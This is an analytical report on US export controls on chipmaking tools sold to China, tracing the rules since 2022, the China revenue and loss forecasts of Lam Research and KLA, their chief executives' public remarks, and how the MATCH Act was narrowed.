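# The chiefs of Lam Research and KLA on US export controls and chipmaking tool sales to China

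## Who leads Lam Research and KLA, and what do US rules stop them selling to China?

Lam Research and KLA are California companies that make chipmaking tools, the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. Applied Materials is the third large US firm in the business. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has limited which tools the three may sell and service in China. BIS says it is concerned that advanced chips made there could serve China's armed forces and its AI industry. China is one of the largest markets for both Lam and KLA, so their chief executives have a large stake in what BIS restricts.

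Tim Archer runs Lam. He studied applied physics at Caltech and spent eighteen years at Novellus Systems, a maker of deposition tools, where he rose to chief operating officer. Lam bought Novellus in 2012 and gave him the same job. He became chief executive in December 2018, after Martin Anstice resigned, almost four years before the US issued the first of the China rules.

Rick Wallace joined KLA as an applications engineer in 1988, after working at Ultratech Stepper and Cypress Semiconductor, and has been chief executive since January 2006. KLA's leadership page still listed him as president and chief executive in late November 2026. It also listed him as a board member of the chip designer Marvell and a former chairman of SEMI, the trade association for the companies that supply chipmakers. SEMI lobbies in Washington on export controls, but its positions are not necessarily his.

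### What the tools do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers. A bare wafer first enters a deposition chamber, where gases react and leave a thin film on its surface, sometimes only a few atoms thick. The fab then coats the film with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine, usually from the Dutch company ASML, projects one layer of the circuit pattern onto it. In the next step, called etch, a plasma (electrically charged gas) in another chamber removes the film wherever the coating has left it bare, leaving one patterned layer. Deposition and etch are Lam's main business, and Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp* ranks the company first in the world in etch and second in deposition.

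Before adding the next layer, the fab checks the one it has just made. Inspection tools scan the wafer with light or electrons and compare each chip with its neighbours to find stray particles and broken lines. Measuring tools check that the new pattern has the right width and lines up with the one beneath. The industry calls this process control, and it is KLA's main business. According to KLA's quarterly report, wafer inspection brought in 51% of revenue in the March 2026 quarter, and patterning tools brought in 18%. KLA also sells tools that process wafers rather than check them, mostly for specialty chips, but these made up only 4% of revenue.

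The wafer goes through this loop dozens of times, and more for the newest designs. Makers of NAND memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, used to shrink the cells but now stack them, so a fab deposits hundreds of alternating films and then etches extremely narrow holes through the whole stack. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI system, is a stack of several DRAM chips, and the fab has to etch vertical channels through them and fill the channels with metal. The most advanced processors have transistors built from stacked sheets of silicon, which the fab makes by depositing layers and then etching away every second one. The investment site Zacks therefore expects AI spending to raise demand for etch and deposition tools.

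Inspection matters more for a different reason, which is that small failure rates compound over many steps. If a chip goes through *n* steps that could each ruin it, and each step goes right with probability *p*, the share of working chips is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.999, 500 steps leave about 61% of the chips working, and 1,000 steps leave about 37%. A fab that doubles its steps has to halve the failure rate at each one to keep the same share of chips working, and it can't fix faults that it hasn't found. Wallace made a version of this case in KLA's July 2026 results, where he said that more sophisticated processor designs and rising complexity in memory were driving demand for process control. He has a commercial interest in that claim, since KLA sells process control tools. KLA's revenue rose 11% in the March quarter, mainly on orders from memory customers, but some of that growth must reflect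 more fabs rather than more inspection per wafer.

Applied Materials competes with Lam in deposition and etch and with KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan is Lam's other big rival. ASML sells lithography machines, which neither Lam nor KLA makes, and competes only through some inspection and measuring tools. KLA has an unusually strong position in its field, with a market share of about 60% according to the Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa. Among Chinese makers, Naura and AMEC sell etch and deposition tools, and Skyverse makes inspection tools.

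### How the controls work

BIS mostly imposes licence requirements, though people in the industry talk about bans. The company must apply for a licence before it ships. For advanced tools going to Chinese-owned fabs, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal, which in practice is close to a ban.

At a June 2026 webinar held by the ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for makers of chip-design software, lawyers from Covington & Burling sorted the controls by destination, end user and end use. Destination controls are the least selective. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, each with a classification number. If a tool's number carries a China restriction, Lam or KLA needs a licence to send it to any fab in the country, even one that makes chips for washing machines.

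End-user controls depend on who is buying, whatever the buyer plans to do with the tool. The best known is BIS's Entity List. Companies need a licence to sell controlled US goods to organisations on it. BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, well before the broader rules.

End-use controls depend on what the fab makes, and are probably the hardest for toolmakers to apply. A seller needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if it knows the item will help make advanced chips in China. Logic chips, such as processors, count as advanced if they are of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, and as mature if they are older. The October 2022 rule set the memory thresholds at 128 layers for NAND and, for DRAM, a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the memory cells are packed) of 18 nanometres. BIS has since rewritten the DRAM test to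 use cell size and density.

BIS applies these thresholds to each fab building, so a company can have a restricted fab and an unrestricted one on the same site. A seller that knows a Chinese fab makes chips, but not whether any are advanced, still needs a licence for many types of software, as the Covington lawyers explained. The same regulation treats chipmaking tools the same way.

BIS also requires US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if the equipment involved is not American. No other rule restricts servicing (repair, spare parts, software and engineers' support for installed tools) as much. Plasma wears away the inside of an etch chamber, so a fab that loses access to parts and engineers will eventually be unable to use the machine. Servicing is also a large business. In the June 2026 quarter,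 Lam Research took $2.47 billion of its $6.72 billion in revenue from customer support, a category that also includes new tools for older generations of chips. Services made up 23% of KLA's revenue in the March quarter.

Lam has a large factory in Malaysia and KLA has one in Singapore, but US export controls can still apply to tools shipped from there. Under the *de minimis* rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made product bound for China if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of it. For certain lithography equipment, the threshold is zero. The foreign direct product rule can cover a tool with hardly any US parts if US technology or software went into its design or into the plant that made it. When BIS extended this rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other countries. Tokyo Electron and ASML therefore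 answer mainly to their own governments. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, is intended to close that gap.

Under these controls, the same model of tool can be legal to sell to one Chinese fab and off limits to another. Suppose an etch machine built for 28-nanometre chips has a classification that carries no China-wide restriction. Lam can sell it without a licence to a company that is not on the Entity List and whose fab makes only mature chips. If the same building also has a 14-nanometre line, Lam needs a licence. It also needs one if the buyer is on the Entity List, even if the fab has never made an advanced chip.

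Much of the equipment in a 28-nanometre fab can also be used to make more advanced chips, so you can't tell much from a tool's specification about what it will make. That is a practical reason to consider the buyer as well as the machine.

### The rules since 2022

BIS began in 2022 by sending Lam, KLA and Applied Materials private "is-informed" letters, which tell a company that specified sales now need a licence. The letters restricted shipments to advanced fabs in China and took effect without the long process of writing a regulation.

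On 7 October 2022 BIS turned the restrictions into rules for everyone. The rules limited China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them, introduced the controls on advanced fabs, and barred US persons from supporting those fabs without a licence. They also extended US jurisdiction over goods made abroad.

In its October 2023 update, BIS regrouped its controls on chipmaking tools and added the zero threshold for some lithography equipment. It also extended the licence requirement for tools beyond China to other countries under a US arms embargo, which made it harder to route a machine through a third country.

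BIS expanded the controls by much more in December 2024. It placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and fabs. It also extended its controls to more foreign-made tools through new versions of the foreign direct product and *de minimis* rules, and confirmed that software keys fall under the same controls as the equipment they unlock.

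Companies on the Entity List could still get around it by buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not listed. BIS responded on 30 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extends the list's limits to any firm owned at least 50% by listed firms. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025.

With the affiliates rule on hold, BIS resumed using letters to restrict sales. In the week before 28 April 2026, it ordered at least a handful of suppliers to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, two people familiar with the matter told Karen Freifeld of Reuters. The sources believed that Lam, KLA and Applied Materials were among the recipients. The letters covered Fab 6 in Shanghai, which belongs to Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, Huali Microelectronics, and a fab called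 8a, which did not appear on Huali's website and which the sources believed was still under construction.

Fab 6 shows why end-use controls are hard to apply. Huali's website describes it as a 28/22-nanometre fab, which would count as mature. But Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips there, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, and planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Only SMIC could already make such chips in China. A US toolmaker relying on the public description could have kept supplying the fab in good faith. The letter removed that uncertainty for the toolmaker, but Hua Hong may still be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese firms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who welcomed the letters, told Freifeld that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments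 from the US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

These letters also make it hard to say exactly what the toolmakers may sell at any given time. BIS does not normally publish them, and news of the Hua Hong orders came from unnamed sources. Some letters later become regulations, as those of 2022 did. Under the Trump administration, BIS has used letters fairly often and has not always turned their restrictions into rules.

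The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold through 10 January 2027. The notice doesn't explain why BIS extended the suspension or why it did so for only two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) tied the extension to the truce. BIS also said that it had not considered the public comments on the affiliates rule and would do so in later rulemaking, so it may change the rule before enforcing it.

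Another large BIS rule followed on 19 November, this one on AI chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. The main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) include tighter checks on whose designs a contract chipmaker may manufacture, but none alters the controls on chipmaking tools. Lam and KLA are therefore still bound by the December 2024 rules and any letters they hold. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese chipmaker can still buy a mature-chip tool without a licence if no other control applies. That will end when the suspension expires on 10 January, unless BIS acts again.

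## How much do the two companies depend on China, and what have the controls cost them?

Since fiscal 2022, Lam and KLA have each earned between about a quarter and a little over two-fifths of their annual revenue in China. Both now sell more there in dollars than before the October 2022 rules. Lam's Chinese revenue grew from about $5.4 billion in the year to June 2022 to about $7.9 billion in the year to June 2026. The controls have still cost both companies sales, since some fabs that used to buy from them no longer can. The size of that loss is uncertain because nobody can observe what they would have sold under looser rules.

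### Revenue from China

Both companies' fiscal years end in June. Most of the dollar figures up to March 2026 come from OpenCapital's quarterly series for Lam, *China — Revenue*, and its matching series for KLA, which ends that month. Both series agree with the companies' filings.

| Period | Lam, China sales | Lam, share of revenue | KLA, China sales | KLA, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
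| Fiscal 2022 | $5.4bn | 31% | $2.7bn | 29% |
| Fiscal 2023 | $4.5bn | 26% | $2.9bn | 27% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.3bn | 42% | $4.2bn | 43% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $6.2bn | 34% | $4.0bn | 33% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $7.9bn | 34% | $3.1bn (nine months) | 31% (nine months) |
| Quarter to September 2025 | $2.28bn | 43% | $1.27bn | 39% |
| Quarter to December 2025 | $1.86bn | 35% | $0.99bn | 30% |
| Quarter to March 2026 | $2.00bn | 34% | $0.83bn | 24% |
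| Quarter to June 2026 | $1.75bn | 26% | – | – |
| Quarter to September 2026 | $2.89bn | 35% | – | – |

Lam assigns revenue to the location of the customer's fab, and KLA to the location it ships to. Both therefore count sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, as China revenue, so the table overstates how much Chinese companies buy. KLA's figures also include equipment for making products other than chips, such as circuit boards. Sales to China made up 31% of KLA's revenue in the September 2022 quarter, but chip process control accounted for only about 25 of those percentage points, according to KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022).

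Lam Research's sales in China rose 27% between the September 2025 quarter and the same quarter a year later, even though China's share of its revenue fell by eight points. Lam's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reported revenue of $5.32 billion for the first of those quarters, with 43%, or $2.28 billion, coming from China. A year later, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026), revenue was $8.22 billion and China's share was 35%, or $2.89 billion. The share fell because sales everywhere else grew faster, rising 75% from $3.04 billion to $5.33 billion.

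A fall in total revenue also made Lam look more dependent on China in fiscal 2024. Its sales to China rose by about $1.8 billion that year, but a slump elsewhere cut its total revenue from about $17.4 billion to $14.9 billion. If total revenue had held steady, China's share would have been about 36% rather than 42%.

Lam may also earn higher margins in China than elsewhere. In the September 2025 quarter, China's share of its revenue rose from 35% to 43%, and its gross margin rose from 50.1% to 50.4%. Lam attributed the margin gain mainly to a better mix of customers but didn't name them, so this is only weak evidence.

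### What the companies forecast and what followed

The companies made the loss forecasts below themselves, from their order books and their reading of new regulations. The forecasts are not audited measures of harm, because an auditor cannot check what a company would have sold under different rules.

| Forecast | Loss forecast | China sales in the year before | China sales in the forecast year |
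|---|---|---|---|
| Lam, October 2022, for 2023 | $2.0–2.5bn | $5.5bn | $4.8bn |
| KLA, October 2022, for 2023 | $0.6–0.9bn | $3.0bn | $3.4bn |
| KLA, December 2024, for 2025 | about $0.5bn | $4.4bn | $4.0bn |
| Lam, late 2025, for 2026 | $0.6bn | $7.5bn | $6.6bn (to September) |

The years in this table are calendar years. A forecast loss is the difference between sales with the controls and what sales would have been without them, so the forecast can be right even if sales rose from one year to the next. KLA could have lost $900 million of orders in 2023 and still sold more in China than in 2022, if other Chinese customers bought enough.

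KLA forecast that the controls would reduce its 2023 sales in China by $600 million to $900 million. If that was right, and no other sales in China replaced the lost ones, KLA would have sold $4.0 billion to $4.3 billion there without the controls. That is 36% to 46% more than in 2022, in a year when KLA was planning for worldwide spending on chipmaking tools to fall by about 20%. Growth that large is possible, given how fast China was building mature-chip fabs, but it seems more likely that the net loss was well below the forecast. KLA described its forecast as a gross figure and said it expected to redirect some of the tools to other customers.

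Lam's Chinese sales fell by about $0.7 billion in 2023. The decline came in the first half of the year, when Lam sold $1.7 billion of tools and support in China, against $2.7 billion in the first half of 2022. Demand for memory was weak everywhere, so the controls weren't the only cause. But BIS had put YMTC, China's main NAND maker, on the Entity List in December 2022, and NAND fabs need a great deal of etch and deposition. That is probably one reason Lam did worse there than KLA.

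After BIS tightened the rules in December 2024, KLA told investors at a Wells Fargo conference that it expected to lose about $500 million of revenue in 2025. About 70% of that was from tools and 30% from services, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Wells Fargo 8th Annual TMT Summit summary* (2026). KLA expected its whole China business to shrink by a little over 20%, or about $0.9 billion to $1 billion, so it attributed only about half of the expected decline to the new controls. Its Chinese sales actually fell by about $0.4 billion, or 10%, and China accounted for 31% of revenue, compared with the high 20s KLA had projected.

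The affiliates rule of September 2025 had little time to hurt Lam's sales, because BIS suspended it on 10 November, about halfway through the December quarter. Lam estimated that restrictions on certain Chinese customers would cost it $200 million in that quarter and $600 million in 2026, Zacks reported. Its Chinese sales did fall by $0.4 billion in the December quarter, but the previous quarter had been exceptionally strong. In the first nine months of 2026 they were 19% higher than a year earlier. The $600 million estimate has not been tested, because the rule has not been in force at any point in 2026.

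The effect of the Hua Hong letters of April 2026 is also hard to see in Lam's figures. Lam's Chinese sales fell from $2.00 billion to $1.75 billion in the quarter after the letters went out, then rose to $2.89 billion in the next, the highest since at least mid-2021. The letters may well have blocked valuable orders, but other Chinese buyers more than made up for any lost orders. Lam nevertheless told investors in its October 2026 filing that expanded licensing requirements had already reduced its revenue from China and that the effect could grow, EconoTimes reported.

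### Why 2023 and 2024 turned out better

Most of the recovery came from fabs that make mature chips. The 2022 rules targeted advanced fabs, and KLA told shareholders at the time that a meaningful amount of its Chinese business was in older generations of chips. China then built many mature fabs, so Lam and KLA had other buyers there for tools they couldn't sell to advanced fabs. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), KLA attributed its roughly flat Chinese sales in the nine months through March 2026 to continued demand for older generations, partly offset by US controls.

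Stockpiling probably helped too, since a fab that expects tighter rules has a reason to buy machines before it needs them. Lam's sales in China doubled between the June and September quarters of 2023, from $0.83 billion to $1.69 billion, and KLA's rose by about 45%. Lam told a UBS conference in late 2024 that larger down payments from new Chinese customers had raised its deferred revenue (money received for goods not yet delivered), according to Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) UBS Global Technology and AI Conference summary* (2026). Those down payments are consistent with stockpiling, but a careful seller would also ask for them from customers with no track record.

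KLA's sales to China fell by 10% in 2025, as would be expected if Chinese buyers had mostly been stockpiling in 2023 and 2024, but Lam's rose by 24%. So either most of the tools bought in those years were for fabs that China was actually building, or buyers kept having new reasons to buy early. In the summer of 2026, for example, the suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November, so unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms had good reason to take delivery in the September quarter. That may explain part of Lam's 65% jump from the quarter before.

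The companies also made their forecasts before they knew exactly what the rules meant. KLA published its estimate on 26 October 2022, nineteen days after the rules came out, and called it preliminary. It was still giving BIS information about its products to work out which ones it could ship. BIS clarified the rules over the following months. A company that isn't sure whether a sale is legal will usually count it as lost, so clarifications tend to lower its estimate of lost sales.

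### Lost servicing

A lost service contract is harder to replace than a lost tool sale. If KLA can't ship an inspection machine to one fab, it can often sell the machine to another, particularly when other customers are waiting for one, but it can't resell a machine already installed in a restricted fab. KLA's service engineers can work elsewhere only if other customers have enough machines to keep them busy.

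Service revenue also recurs. It depends mainly on how many machines customers have installed and how heavily they use them, as KLA explained in its filing, and much of it comes from contracts. When BIS blocks a service contract, the toolmaker loses revenue every year the fab would have run the machine, not just once as with a blocked tool sale. KLA forecast that services would account for 10–15% of its loss from the controls in 2023 (about $60 million to $135 million) and 30% in 2025.

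When a tool sale is blocked, the company also loses the revenue from supporting that tool. Lam told the UBS conference that it earns more from supporting a tool over its lifetime than from selling it, according to Quartr's summary. More than half of the revenue from a lost sale would therefore have arrived after the sale, mostly too late to count in a one-year forecast, so the companies' forecasts probably understate the loss. The loss is easy to miss in their accounts because customers elsewhere keep installing machines. KLA's worldwide service revenue rose 16% in the nine months to March 2026.

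### Why shipments from the US fell while sales held up

Direct shipments from the US to China fell by 34% in 2025, yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA made a combined $19 billion in revenue there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Lam and KLA accounted for about $11.5 billion of that, roughly $1 billion more than in 2024.

US shipment statistics count goods that leave the US for China, while the toolmakers count revenue from customers in China wherever the machine was built. An etch tool that Lam builds in Malaysia and sends to a fab in Shanghai adds to its Chinese revenue but isn't counted as a US export to China. KLA has manufacturing subsidiaries in Singapore, Israel, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to its *Annual report* (2026). A company that moves production from California to Asia can therefore reduce its US shipments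 to China without losing sales there.

Services widen the gap between what the companies earn in China and what they ship there from the US, because a repair by a local engineer in Wuhan brings in revenue but requires few or no shipments. Lam Research (2026) reported revenue of $5.84 billion for the March 2026 quarter, including $2.11 billion from its customer support business, which does more than repairs. Revenue and shipments can also fall in different periods, because the companies sometimes record revenue months after a machine has left the factory.

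Tariffs gave the companies another reason to ship from Asia. In April 2025 China imposed steep tariffs on American goods in response to the Trump administration's own, and machines built in Malaysia or Singapore could avoid them. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because the companies report revenue by the customer's location, not the factory's. The gap alone is not evidence of evasion, because US controls can apply to tools made in Asia too, and many sales to mature fabs need no licence.

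### AI demand and the outlook for China

Demand for AI chips has more than made up for the sales lost to the controls, at least in total revenue. KLA's sales grew by $940 million in the nine months to March 2026, and China contributed only $8 million of that. Customers in Korea, mostly memory makers, contributed $485 million. KLA (2026) then reported revenue of $4.14 billion for the September quarter, 29% more than a year earlier. Lam's sales outside China grew by about $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026, several times the largest loss from the controls that it has forecast for any single year since 2023.

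The controls may still have cost Lam and KLA sales, because memory makers in Korea would presumably have bought the same machines even if the two companies had been free to sell more in China. How much they lose depends on whether they have spare capacity. When they can't make enough machines to meet demand, they can sell a tool that BIS keeps out of China to another customer and lose little, but when demand is weak they lose the sale. The controls therefore hurt least in a boom like the present one, and the same rules could cost the companies much more in the next downturn.

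The companies expect the boom to last. Lam put worldwide spending on chipmaking tools at about $95 billion in 2024. In July 2026 KLA expected spending in the low $150 billions for the year, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in DIGITIMES that by October KLA's executives expected more than $200 billion in 2027.

China should therefore make up a smaller share of revenue even if sales there hold steady. In the March 2026 quarter, KLA's sales in China rose 5% from a year earlier, but their share of its revenue fell from 26% to 24%. Lam expected China to fall below 30% of its sales in 2026, according to Rallies' *Lam Research Forecasts China Revenue Below 30% in 2026*, a market-news item and so weaker evidence than a filing. The item gave the period as fiscal 2026, which ended with China at 34%. If Lam meant the calendar year, it may still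 miss that target. China supplied 32% of its revenue from January to September, and Lam has forecast revenue of about $8.6 billion for the December quarter. To finish the year below 30%, it would have to keep China to about 25% of that, or less than $2.2 billion. The affiliates rule is due to return on 10 January 2027, which gives some Chinese buyers a reason to take delivery before the year ends.

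## What have Archer and Wallace said, and what have their companies sought in Washington?

Archer and Wallace have said little in public about what the export rules should be. They have mostly discussed the controls when analysts asked how they would affect sales, and KLA's finance chief, Bren Higgins, has often answered instead of Wallace. In Washington, US toolmakers have complained that they face stricter rules than their Japanese and Dutch rivals. The MATCH Act would tighten the rules for those rivals, and its first version would also have tightened them for Lam and KLA.

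### What the chiefs have said

Wallace's most pointed remark on the controls dates from April 2023, six months after the first rules. KLA had just announced that the US government had clarified some points and that the company could resume some shipments it had held back. When an analyst on the earnings call asked how other multinationals operating in China were assessing the controls and planning new capacity there, Wallace replied that they were still trying to find out exactly what they could do. "It was hard enough for us to get the clarification," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls*. He was complaining that the rules were hard to interpret and didn't say whether he thought they were a good idea.

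He said even less after BIS expanded the controls in December 2024. He mentioned the new controls in his opening remarks on KLA's January 2025 earnings call only to say that the company had beaten the midpoint of its forecast despite them. Higgins hoped that licences would recover some of the roughly $500 million KLA expected to lose that year, but he didn't count on getting any because the government had taken so long over applications in previous years. KLA had also removed about $450 million of orders from its backlog because of the new rules.

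Later in the call, an analyst asked what losing Chinese fabs would do to the service business. An executive not named in the transcript, probably Higgins, said that service growth would slow in 2025 and that KLA would have to move engineers to other customers. But he expected KLA to win some of the business back over the very long term. He argued that if the controls stop some fabs from supplying chips, someone has to add that capacity elsewhere, and KLA can sell tools and services there.

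By that argument, the controls seem less of a threat to KLA than to a company with a weaker market position. But the argument depends on customers building fabs they wouldn't otherwise have built. In March 2025 Higgins distinguished this from sending a blocked machine to another customer, which he called "just a pull forward of business", since that customer would have bought one later anyway.

Higgins was speaking at an investor conference with Wallace beside him. The analyst CJ Muse had asked whether KLA had removed all the China risk from its forecasts, and what share of sales China would normally provide. In the transcript, *KLA at Cantor Fitzgerald Conference* (2025), only Higgins answers. He expected China's share to settle at 20–25%. Chinese fabs had bought unusually heavily, he said, while customers elsewhere were cutting back. But China was still far from its goal of making most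 of its own chips, so he expected its fabs to keep spending $25 billion to $30 billion a year on tools.

Archer was more forthcoming two months later, at a Bernstein conference in New York. Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon asked him about the risk of further controls, including the chance that the president might one day cut off everything. Archer said that the October 2022 rules had cost Lam about $2 billion, mainly by stopping sales to makers of NAND with many layers. He said that further restrictions, which he dated to January 2025, had cut that year's forecast by about $700 million. (Lam's sales in China still rose in 2025.) His answer to the risk was to grow faster in advanced chips elsewhere, so that China would matter less. He called this a way to address "a risk that we otherwise don't really have a means to address", according to the transcript, *GLAM Research at Bernstein Conference* (2025)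 (the title misspells Lam).

Archer was talking to investors, who wanted to know what Lam would earn if new rules came, so his remark isn't good evidence of what Lam was doing in Washington. It is an odd thing for the head of a large US company to say about a government policy, since companies often lobby against policies.

Rasgon then asked about Chinese toolmakers. Archer said that they had grown because the controls kept Lam out and left Chinese fabs with no other supplier. A toolmaker improves its machines by running wafers through them, so he assumed that the Chinese companies were becoming more capable, at least in tools for older chips. That is probably the first point an opponent of the controls would make, but Archer drew no conclusion about policy. He said that those older applications weren't core to Lam's growth strategy. Those applications still brought in much of Lam's revenue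 from China.

He also acknowledged that government intervention can help toolmakers. In 2020, Lam expected worldwide spending on chipmaking tools to reach at most $70 billion by about 2024, but the actual figure was far higher. Archer attributed part of the difference to governments wanting chips made in their own regions. He said fabs spread around the world are a bit less efficient than fabs concentrated in a few places, so the industry needs slightly more equipment to make the same chips.

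Wallace talked about AI demand, packaging and services in his opening remarks on KLA's July 2026 earnings call. He didn't mention China or the export rules, though Congress was by then considering new controls on chipmaking tools.

Archer has said more than Wallace about the controls' effects, and has made a specific claim about Chinese competitors. This may be because KLA has a stronger hold on its market. In these appearances, neither man asked for looser rules or endorsed tighter ones.

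### What the companies want from Washington

KLA has wanted clear rules and faster licences. Wallace described the effort it took to get an answer from the government, and Higgins complained about the delays.

US toolmakers as a group have demanded equal treatment. They have argued that they are still at a disadvantage even though Japan and the Netherlands have adopted some controls of their own, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). Servicing is the clearest example. US rules bar Lam, KLA and Applied Materials from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but Japan and the Netherlands let Tokyo Electron and ASML do it, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explained in June 2026. The Japanese and Dutch companies both keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to maintain their machines.

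The US could make the rules equal by loosening its own or by getting its allies to tighten theirs. Toolmakers would presumably prefer looser rules, but there is little sign that Congress would accept them.

SEMI's members include ASML and Tokyo Electron as well as Lam and KLA, so it can't easily campaign for tougher rules on the foreign companies. Lobbying disclosures don't show what each company wants, because US law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took.

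Continued sales to mature-chip fabs are worth more to Lam and KLA than having any of these requests granted. The first version of the MATCH Act put many of those sales at risk.

### What the MATCH Act would have done

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 2 April 2026. Republicans and Democrats sponsored it in both chambers. By then BIS had made no major update to its controls on chipmaking tools for more than a year, and the Trump administration had loosened some controls on AI chips.

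According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors wanted to stop Chinese companies from using subsidiaries and front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers, and from turning to companies in allied countries for tools and servicing that US companies couldn't provide. The sponsors also presented the bill as good for American business. In the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts said that the existing arrangement "puts American companies last".

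The bill's first control was a ban on selling certain tools anywhere in China. It covered any tool that Chinese companies couldn't make in volume to the standard of the market leader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) named four types that had to be on the list:

- deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines, which project the pattern through a film of water
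- cryogenic etch tools
- tools that etch and fill the vertical channels through stacked chips
- tools that deposit cobalt

It also put every tool under three export classification numbers on the list unless the government decided otherwise. One of those numbers covers inspection and test equipment, so KLA had reason to worry too. The ban exempted foreign companies' existing fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an.

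The second control would have cut off every fab belonging to five companies: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. It would also have covered their affiliates and partners, and Chinese toolmakers. At these sites the restrictions would have applied to practically any item containing US technology, whatever chips the fab made. BIS's letters of April 2026 had stopped certain shipments to two Hua Hong fabs, but the bill would have covered all of the company's fabs.

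The government would also have had to refuse licences for servicing at those sites. The bill's definition of servicing covered remote troubleshooting, software updates and training.

Allied governments had 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the US would impose its own on their companies' tools, claiming jurisdiction over any machine that contained any amount of controlled US content or a chip made with US technology. Almost every modern chipmaking tool would meet that test. The US could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and could lift the controls on a country that later adopted matching ones.

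The US also had to tighten its own rules within the same 150 days, whether or not its allies agreed to anything.

### How the bill shrank

Two weeks later Baumgartner offered a much narrower version. Reuters attributed the cuts to pushback from allies and US technology companies, but did not say what Lam or KLA had done.

| | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Narrower version, mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
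| New China-wide tool bans | DUV immersion lithography, cryogenic etch and others | DUV immersion lithography kept; cryogenic etch dropped |
| Named chipmakers | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC | CXMT, SMIC and YMTC |
| Which of their fabs | All | Those already closed to US tools |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, with refusal as policy | Licence required, without that policy |

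The change on cryogenic etch directly benefited Lam, which competes with Tokyo Electron in making these tools. A cryogenic etcher chills the wafer so the plasma can cut very deep, narrow holes with straighter walls. NAND makers need such holes, which get harder to cut as chips gain more layers. Archer told the Bernstein conference that NAND makers would eventually spend $40 billion upgrading older capacity to more than 200 layers, and that over 75% of the money would go to kinds of equipment Lam sells.

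That figure is worldwide. Lam's immediate loss from a ban in China would probably have been much smaller, because YMTC, the obvious Chinese customer, has been on the Entity List since 2022. But the original bill would also have stopped Lam from selling cryogenic tools to any other Chinese-owned fab, including one making mature chips, and would have prevented new uses for them in China.

Dropping Hua Hong from the bill and limiting it to fabs already closed to US tools may have been worth more, because those changes protected sales of ordinary etch, deposition and inspection tools to mature fabs.

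The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the narrower bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April.

### Why toolmakers might oppose equal rules

Suppose Lam sells $100 million of tools a year to a Hua Hong fab that makes only mature chips, and Tokyo Electron sells it $50 million. Under the original bill, neither could sell it anything. The two companies would face the same rules, but Lam would lose $100 million a year in sales. At an advanced SMIC fab, which Lam already can't supply, the bill would cost Lam nothing and would hurt Tokyo Electron. So whether a US toolmaker should support the bill depends on how many fabs of each kind it covers, and the original version covered a great many that US companies could still supply.

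Lam wouldn't gain much if Tokyo Electron lost a Chinese customer, because Lam couldn't serve that customer either and the business would probably go to Chinese toolmakers. ChinaTalk judged that Chinese etch and deposition tools were already at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, though perhaps slower and in short supply, while China had no good replacement for ASML's lithography machines. That gives Lam more reason than ASML to worry about permanently losing customers to Chinese rivals.

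A US toolmaker could also doubt that its foreign rivals would ever face the same rules in practice. US companies must comply with US rules immediately, but allied governments could resist, and ChinaTalk expected the administration would probably enforce the bill no further than it had to. China might also retaliate, which could threaten the large revenue Lam and KLA earn there.

Another objection is that a law is harder to reverse than a BIS rule. ChinaTalk said the controls would be nearly permanent if Congress passed them, although the original House bill would have expired after five years.

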